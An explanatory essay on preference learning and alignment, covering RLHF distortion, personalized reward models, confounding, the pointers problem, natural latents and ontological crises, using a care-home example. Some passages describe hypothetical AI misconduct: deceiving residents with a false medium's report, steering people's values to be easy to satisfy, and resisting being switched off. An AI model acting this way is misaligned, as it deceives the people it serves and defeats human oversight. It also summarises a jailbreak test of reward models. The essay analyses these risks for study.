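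Random errors can therefore carry information about how much people care. But they carry almost none once preferences are strong, because a resident who values B at 10 and one who values it at 100 both choose it practically every time. Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility a method achieves. When all residents reliably picked what they valued more, the ratio was 4.0 / 0.6 = 6.7.

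In their model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and β measures how consistently people choose. If each person supplies only one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

even with an unlimited number of people. The proof uses a small group that values one option highly and a large group that values all the others slightly. With the right group sizes, every option wins half of its comparisons, so no method can tell which one has the highest average. If β is 5, someone who values one option at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one more than 99% of the time, yet the limit is still about 2.5. No method can then promise more than about 39% of the best possible average.

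Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a mix of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other mix. The corresponding guarantee for RLHF at β = 5 is only about 16%, and it applies only when the trained model is free to give any answer. Developers normally keep the trained model close to the original, and RLHF's worst-case distortion then grows exponentially with β. When no set of rewards fits all the comparisons, the fitted rewards match frequently compared pairs better than rarely compared ones. If the model can hardly use the frequently compared answers, it has to choose among those whose rewards fit badly. Direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

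These are worst cases, and a better method does not always give a better result. If the residents reliably choose what they value more, Nash learning also picks A, because A wins 60% of the time. Gölz and colleagues apply their results to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits the Bradley–Terry formula to users' choices between answers from two unnamed language models. In principle, the top model could be roughly β times less useful to the average user than another model on the list. For some ways of choosing which models to compare, the gap has no limit. They find this concerning because the leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often. They did not measure the gap in practice.

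### A distribution, a type or a set

The analyst can represent the missing context in more detail by giving each option a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward with noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose this method, which they call distributional preference learning. One version uses a bell curve with a mean and a variance, and another spreads probability over ten evenly spaced values. A wide distribution suggests that people disagree about the option for reasons the model doesn't record. But the method draws the rewards of two options independently, so it can't represent that the residents who dislike A are the same ones who value B.

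A hidden type for each person can represent this. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses a network to summarise several of one person's choices as a short list of numbers, z. The reward then depends on z as well as on the option. This requires more than one choice per person, because a hidden variable with a single effect can always be treated as part of that effect's noise. If each resident chooses between A and B once, trust is indistinguishable from random error. If each chooses twice, we would expect 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% to give the same answer both times under independent errors, but all of them to do so under a fixed type.

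The free-parameter approach keeps every reward function that fits the data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) describe which reward functions remain indistinguishable however much data of a given kind is collected. Like Manski with his bounds, they prefer to describe this ambiguity rather than add assumptions until only one answer is left. The ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also lead to the same decision. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged. This makes no difference for an AI that only chooses among answers to that prompt, but it could matter for one that can influence which prompts people write.

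Let s be how much more the 60% value A than B, and t how much more the 40% value B than A. The methods then give different advice about morning care:

| Representation | What the residents' choices show | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| One reward plus noise | A leads by 0.41 | A for everyone |
| A bell curve for each option | A has the higher mean, but the spreads are unknown | A for everyone, if ranked by the mean |
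| A type for each resident | 60% want A and 40% want B | Whichever each resident prefers |
| A set of rewards | s and t are both positive | B for everyone if t is more than 1.5 times s, A if it is less |

If the home can run both arrangements, giving each resident the preferred one yields an average utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6, and nobody has to compare utilities between people. If it can run only one, knowing everyone's type isn't enough, because the decision depends on the ratio of t to s. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot always determine that ratio. In their proof, one option is worth 0 to everybody. In one case, the other option is worth 3 to half of the people and −1 to the rest, for an average of +1. In a second case, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. Half of the people choose each option in both cases.

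Poddar and colleagues face a related difficulty, because their method learns rewards on very different scales for different people. They replace each reward with the probability that the person would prefer that option to the other options in the data. This puts everyone's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, which helps when training an AI to serve people individually. But averaging those probabilities over people would produce the Borda count again, so the rescaling does not solve the problem of choosing one option for everyone.

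### Jailbreaks and simulated users

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on a public dataset in which annotators compared chatbot answers. The annotators chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model wasn't given the criterion the annotator had used, so the criterion was hidden context. But it could be inferred from the prompts, because most of the harmlessness prompts tried to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

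They then fitted reward models based on Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023, and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each of 187 test pairs contained one safe answer and one jailbroken answer. A separate test measured how often the reward models agreed with people about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful:

| Training data and method | Scored the jailbroken answer higher | Agreed on the more helpful answer |
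|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, bell curves | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both, bell curves, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, ten values | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, ten values, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions ranked answers by the bottom 1% of their reward distributions. A jailbroken answer tends to be both helpful and harmful, so its distribution is wide and its worst case is poor. The cautious version with ten values failed on 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard method. Without the caution, both distributional methods did worse than the standard one, so the improvement came from planning for bad cases, which a single reward does not allow. The experiment tested only the reward models' scores, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on them.

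The distributions also helped to detect hidden context. When they were bell curves, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in reward for a model trained only on helpfulness labels, 77% for one trained only on harmlessness labels, and 53% for one trained on both. A developer who saw a similar drop after merging two datasets would have reason to suspect that the annotators had applied different standards.

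Poddar and colleagues tested hidden types with simulated users. One user always preferred the more helpful answer and another the more honest one, and the reward model was given two to eight of a user's earlier choices. With GPT-2, it predicted new choices with 74.8% accuracy, compared with 49.8% for the standard method and 49.6% for distributional preference learning. This comparison favours hidden types because the researchers had removed every pair on which the two users agreed. On the remaining pairs, any single ranking is right for one user and wrong for the other, so it can do no better than chance if both appear equally often. With four users, who sometimes agreed, accuracy was 61.5% with hidden types and 53.5% with the standard method. When two users ranked four kinds of pet and disagreed only about the middle two, the standard method was right 94.9% of the time, compared with 100%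 for hidden types.

Researchers have kept developing the approach. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) extends Poddar and colleagues' implementation to general preference data. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still treats standard RLHF's bias towards the majority as a problem to solve. Its method infers a user's type from a few comparisons and trains the language model itself to behave differently for different types. These models can serve each user without naming the types, but like the hidden groups in the first home, a type that matches trust would not be labelled as trust.

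### When trust also decides who answers

In the morning-care example, everyone answered the same question, so the AI was at least right that 60% of residents preferred A. In the first home, 80% of the residents in the exercise class trust the staff. Suppose the AI asks them whether they want blunt or gentle feedback on their exercises, and suppose trusting residents want it blunt and distrusting residents want it gentle. In the records, 80% prefer blunt feedback, but only 50% would if the staff enrolled everybody. Trust is now an unobserved confounder because it affects both which question a resident gets and how they answer it.

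Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that the same thing can happen whenever users judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Medical experts, for example, ask more specialised questions than other users and prefer more technical answers. A model trained on their choices might predict that everyone who asks a specialised question wants a technical answer.

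A causal analysis can treat each prompt and pair of answers as a treatment and the person's choice as its outcome. The records then show what people would choose if shown any given comparison, as long as two conditions hold. Whatever determines people's choices must be unrelated to which comparisons they see, and every comparison must have some chance of appearing. No dataset contains every possible text, so in practice the second condition has to apply to features such as topic, tone and accuracy. These must include every feature that affects people's choices, and every combination of them must occur.

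To test the effect of confounding, they used Siththaranjan and colleagues' relabelled data. Half of the simulated annotators judged helpfulness and half judged harmlessness. The researchers varied how often the prompt matched the annotator's goal, from half of the time, when goal and prompt were unrelated, to always, as in the original dataset. The basic model received the goal as an extra input. A second model used a shared summary of the text and a separate scoring network for each goal. A third, adversarial model also learned to remove from that summary anything that would reveal the goal, so that it could not rely on the type of prompt. When the prompts did not match the annotator's goal, the models predicted choices with these accuracies:

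| Share of training prompts that matched the goal | Basic | Separate scoring | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial model did best when some training prompts didn't match, but it had no advantage when all of them did. On matching prompts, by contrast, accuracy rose slightly with confounding and reached 68.4% for the adversarial model, so a developer who tested only on data like the training data would have seen no problem. The models also received each annotator's goal as input. The experiment did not test the harder case of an AI that lacks a variable for the goal, as the AI in the home lacks one for trust.

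Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a similar problem when two features of the answers themselves were correlated. They defined a reward that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and fitted a standard model that was given neither score. When the two scores were uncorrelated in training, the model was right about 64.5% of test pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. When the training correlation was 0.9, this fell to 57.8%. The correlation in the full dataset they drew on was 0.63.

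They argue that better model designs can help only to a limited extent, and that developers should change how they collect data. Annotators could give reasons for their choices, which might reveal a goal nobody had recorded, or developers could assign prompts at random. In the first home, the AI could ask a random sample of all residents the question about feedback, whether or not they attend the class. It would then learn that half of them want blunt feedback, but not which half cares more.

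## What if the concept refers to nothing?

So far, the nurse's word "trust" has referred to something real, even when the AI's model had no variable for it. A concept such as "ghost" can also be unmapped because it refers to nothing. People can still value what such a concept describes and act on that value, so an AI that serves them needs some way to handle it.

### Values that depend on inferred variables

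*The Pointers Problem* describes a person as having a causal model and picking the action with the highest expected utility. Her utility depends mainly on latent variables, which she infers. These can include the happiness of people she has never thought about, because she can choose between two actions by working out only what each would change.

People want the things they value to be real, not just to seem real. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. A genocide in a remote country would rarely appear in the pictures, so people would rank a world lower for it only if the mass graves had made the news. The AI might conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would help only if they could predict the results, and some actions might not fit their model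 of the world, as genetic engineering would not have fit a premodern thinker's.

Yet the things people value are defined inside their own models. The pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to a person's latent variables, and what "correspond" means. Without an answer, an AI that plans with the person's model may make wrong predictions, while one that plans with its own model may have no inputs for the person's utility function.

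A value can refer to something real even if nobody can check whether it is satisfied. Wentworth gives the example of people who pay to have their names engraved on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. If the engraver left the names off, the buyers might never find out, but they would still have been cheated. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, there is nothing to find out about the ghosts' happiness.

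### Incense for the dead

Suppose some residents of the home burn incense in a remembrance room for the ghosts of people who died there. The manager wants to turn the room into an exercise room, which would raise the recovery rate from 0.50 to 0.55. The residents give recovery a utility of 10 and the ghosts' happiness a utility of 2. Their model of the world gives these figures:

| | Recovery rate | Chance that the ghosts are happy | Expected utility |
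|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the room | 0.50 | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| Convert it | 0.55 | 0.2 | 5.9 |

The residents therefore want to keep the room. The AI's model contains no ghosts, and we can assume that it is right.

If the analyst treats the ghosts' happiness as noise, it is the same under both policies and cancels out, as trust did when the staff chose between locked doors and escorted walks. The AI then recommends converting the room, which is 0.5 better on recovery alone. A sceptic might welcome this advice, but the representation implies that ghosts exist, are happy with some probability, and are indifferent to the room, which neither the sceptic nor the residents believe. The residents also burn incense for the ghosts, which suggests that this is not their model, since they would have no reason to do so if they thought they could not affect the ghosts.

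An analyst who treats the missing concept as an unobserved confounder will find something real. If the residents who burn incense also avoid the old wing after dark, the common cause is their belief in ghosts, which has causes and effects and can be measured by asking them. Trust was both the hidden cause of attendance and what the nurse valued, but the residents value the ghosts' happiness, not their own belief in ghosts.

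An AI that confused the two could convert the room and tell the residents that a medium had found the ghosts delighted. If everyone believed it, the plan would score 5.5 + 2.0 = 7.5, more than either option in the table. But in the residents' model, the ghosts' happiness doesn't depend on what anyone tells the residents, so the AI would have changed their beliefs without achieving what they value, and converting the room would still be worth only 5.9. The residents' distress at losing the room would be real, and the manager can count it against the conversion, but it is separate from the loss in their model and need not be as large.

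The analyst could also leave the ghosts' happiness as a free parameter. She did this with the share of trusting residents, but that range contained a correct value and evidence could narrow it, whereas no value is correct for the ghosts' happiness. The decision rules still produce a recommendation. If she assumes only that the ghosts would be no happier if the manager converted the room, keeping it could lose at most 0.5 and converting it could lose up to 1.5, so minimax regret favours keeping it. The manager would then give up recoveries to avoid a loss that cannot occur, because there are no ghosts.

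The analyst might prefer to fix the parameter, using either the residents' figures of 0.9 and 0.2 or zero for both policies. Either way, she is deciding how much the residents' concern should count, and no data could show that she chose the wrong number. She can still tell them that the room is worth keeping if they value it, for any reason, at more than 0.5.

### When another model must contain the concept

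For most concepts, it is less clear than for ghosts whether they refer to anything. If nobody can find the concept of trust in the AI's model, the nurse might want to know whether the model has to contain it. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which one agent can be sure that another's model contains the first agent's concept, whatever that model's internal structure.

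Take the nurse and the AI as the two agents, and let X₁ and X₂ be two things that both can observe. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The nurse and the AI assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Each has a latent variable that fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂. Once its value is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation.

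Under these assumptions, the nurse's latent variable is guaranteed to be a function of the AI's, whichever one the AI uses, if and only if we can also work out the nurse's variable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. This extra condition is called redundancy, and a variable that meets both conditions is called a natural latent.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. The temperature is redundant because measuring any one region gives it. It also mediates because, given the temperature, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region provide almost no further information about those in a distant region. Any model that fully explains how the two regions are related must therefore determine the temperature, at least approximately, even if it has no variable by that name.

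In the exact case, we can prove that the nurse's variable N is a function of the AI's variable A. By redundancy, N = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Given A, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both equal N, so N is independent of itself given A. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it does not vary, so N has only one possible value for each value of A.

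For the converse, suppose N is a function of every latent variable the AI might use. The AI could use X₁ itself, because once X₁ is known, nothing about it remains uncertain, so it is independent of X₂. The AI could use X₂ for the same reason. N must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Exact redundancy is rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version:

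H(N | A) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

H(N | A) is the average uncertainty about N that remains once A is known, measured in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. ε_med measures how dependent X₁ and X₂ remain once A is known. ε_red is the most uncertainty about N that remains after seeing only X₁ or only X₂.

In the worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is in effect whichever side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, and seeing it leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the first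 majority to within about 0.12 bits.

### Trust, doors and smoke detectors

Trust does badly on this test if the only observations are one look at a resident's door and whether they have given the staff a key. By the earlier figures, trust makes the two independent, so mediation holds. But half of the residents trust the staff, so there is one bit of uncertainty about trust, and seeing either the door or the key alone leaves 0.79 bits. The theorem's limit is then about 1.57 bits, more than the original one bit, so it guarantees nothing. An AI could use the door as its latent variable, predict doors and keys as well as the nurse does, and have no variable that determines trust.

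Longer records could change this. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into a few large batches, such as the first and second 500 rolls of a die, because their error bound grows with the number of observables. Suppose the AI records each resident's door once a day for two 30-day months, and that only trust affects how often the door is open. Either month's records alone would leave less than 0.01 bits of uncertainty about trust. Any variable in the AI's model that explains why a resident's two months resemble each other must then determine trust to within 0.02 bits. If an analyst can't find trust in such a model, she should keep looking or check whether the AI predicts the doors correctly.

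But something other than trust might link the two months. If some residents like fresh air and leave their doors open whatever they think of the staff, their months will also be similar for that reason. Accounting for trust alone then doesn't make the months independent, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Even without the theorem's guarantee, a translation could exist, because the AI could still have a variable for trust. Two nurses who trained together could likewise share a concept that neither had to form. So a failed test gives the analyst no reason to think that trust refers to nothing.

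A passed test doesn't show that a concept refers to what people think it does, either. Suppose the residents believe that the ghosts are content exactly when incense is burning, and two detectors in the remembrance room reliably register the smoke. The ghosts' contentment, as the residents conceive of it, can then be worked out from either detector, and the detectors are independent given it, so it is a natural latent. The AI's variable for burning incense determines it. The translation turns a claim about ghosts into a claim about incense, because the theorem concerns only what the two models predict. But the residents burn incense for the ghosts' sake, and wouldn't be satisfied to learn that what they valued was the smoke.

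### Carrying a utility function into a new model

An analyst who can't get a guarantee could look for the closest match instead. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a way to do this for an agent that replaces its model of the world. The paper opens with an agent that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms as it understood them, which would leave its goal undefined. One review of *The Pointers Problem* notes that Wentworth's question is very similar, except that he translates from a person's model to an AI's.

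De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The procedure looks for a map φ from new states to old ones, and a second map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, which need not be an exact inverse. Both maps can be random, so that one state corresponds to a mixture of others. They should make these approximations as close as possible:

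- T₁ˣ ≈ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ and T₀ˣ ≈ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹, for every action x
- A₁ ≈ A₀φ and A₀ ≈ A₁φ⁻¹

Under the first, the agent should be able to predict an action's result in the new model by translating its state into the old model, predicting the result there, and translating back. Under the others, the same should hold in the opposite direction, and observations should match. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and minimises the total. The agent can then score a state in the new model by translating it with φ and applying its old utility function.

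He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to be at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. After ten runs of a simple search, the best map matched each end with the same end. It matched the new middle square with each of the two old inner squares with a probability of about one half. The translated utility was 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as one would hope.

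The same procedure could carry the residents' values into the AI's model. If the AI's model has one state for an open remembrance room and another for a converted one, the best φ maps them to a 0.9 and a 0.2 probability that the ghosts are happy. The two models then match perfectly, and the AI keeps the room, since the utilities are still 6.8 and 5.9. If the AI's model doesn't record what happened to the room, one state must represent both cases. The best φ then gives the ghosts a 0.55 chance of being happy under either policy, which is the average of the two probabilities, so their happiness no longer affects the choice, just as when the analyst treated it as noise.

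The AI's answer depends on whether it keeps track of a room, not on whether ghosts exist. The analyst would also see a perfect match in the first case, and so would have no warning that anything was wrong.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. Even for the corridor, the search settled on several different answers, and he reports the best one. The method also assumes that the agent's actions and sensors stay the same, which would not be true of a nurse who sees residents' faces and an AI that reads door sensors. He invites readers to look for better solutions and suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

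### Revising or dropping the value

Perhaps the residents should give up their concern for the ghosts. Someone who wants ghosts to be happy may mean only that any ghosts there are should be happy. In that case, if there are no ghosts, the manager disappoints nobody by converting the room, and the residents lose nothing.

Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave the problem its name, considers this response in a 2021 follow-up that shares the title *The Pointers Problem*. He grants that the absence of ghosts seems harmless at first, and so makes the example harder. Imagine people who justify honesty, hard work and not murdering their relatives by the happiness of their ancestors' ghosts. Learning that there are no ghosts would threaten most of what they value. Even this need not trouble an AI that could infer how they would change their minds, since it could serve the values they would then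 have. The serious difficulty arises when they wouldn't trust their own reaction. Demski describes three ways they might respond:

- They could keep their values and give up only the explanation. In the home, the residents might keep the room as a place to remember the dead.
- They could drop everything they had justified by ghosts. The manager could then convert the room without objection.
- They could sort through their values, keeping those they would have come to hold anyway and dropping those that the belief had distorted.

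He thinks people in this position would need philosophical help to choose, so an AI that predicted their first reaction and acted on it would serve them badly.

The review of Wentworth's post proposes a way to prepare for such a discovery. It defines the person's utility on a loose model, and requires every more detailed hypothesis about the world to come with a map into that model. People can then learn a great deal without their values becoming undefined. If the residents' starting model includes a state without ghosts, and they have given that state a utility, the AI can look up that utility. If the model has no such state, the AI must either reject the hypothesis that there are no ghosts or translate it into a state where ghosts are happy or unhappy.

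Dropping the value is much less appealing for concepts that are only partly mistaken. Demski points out that many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that reinforce one another, rather than a single hidden condition. A detailed model might track all of these problems and have no variable for depression. People who had thought of it as one thing would still have good reason to want it gone. Trust could be similar. Open doors, spare keys and attendance might reinforce one another with no single attitude behind them, but the nurse would still care about residents who shut themselves in their rooms. Friendships don't appear in physics, so people might have few values left if they had to drop every value whose concept was missing from the most accurate model available.

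Demski doubts that we should aim for the best translation, partly because there may be no good one, in which case he would like the attempt to fail gracefully. He suggests instead that the person who wants help should have reason to believe, by the standards of her own model, that the AI's estimates track the truth about what she cares about. Agreement between her estimates and the AI's would be the wrong target, because the AI could achieve it by fooling her.

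Demski's standard allows the nurse to trust the AI more than herself. He compares this to trusting a psychiatrist who has won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression, even if the theory divides the illness in unfamiliar ways. The nurse could accept an AI's estimates of trust that differed from her own. The residents have no estimate of the ghosts' happiness to assess, so by this standard the AI's failure is visible, and it cannot pass off incense or reassurance as a substitute. Demski adds that people might not need accurate estimates of everything they value if they had good reason to expect the AI's policies to turn out well. They might even want it to set an unhelpful concept aside.

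Leaving the revision to the residents gives the AI a reason to influence it. If the AI will serve whatever values they end up with, it may steer them towards values that are easy to satisfy, for instance by undermining their belief so that nobody objects to the exercise room. Demski considers having the AI serve only the values people hold now. It would then gain nothing by changing their later values, but its goals would shift whenever theirs did. Fixing the goals on the day people switch the AI on would be more stable, but the AI might then keep the room for the ghosts after the last believer had changed her mind, and might stop anyone from switching it off.
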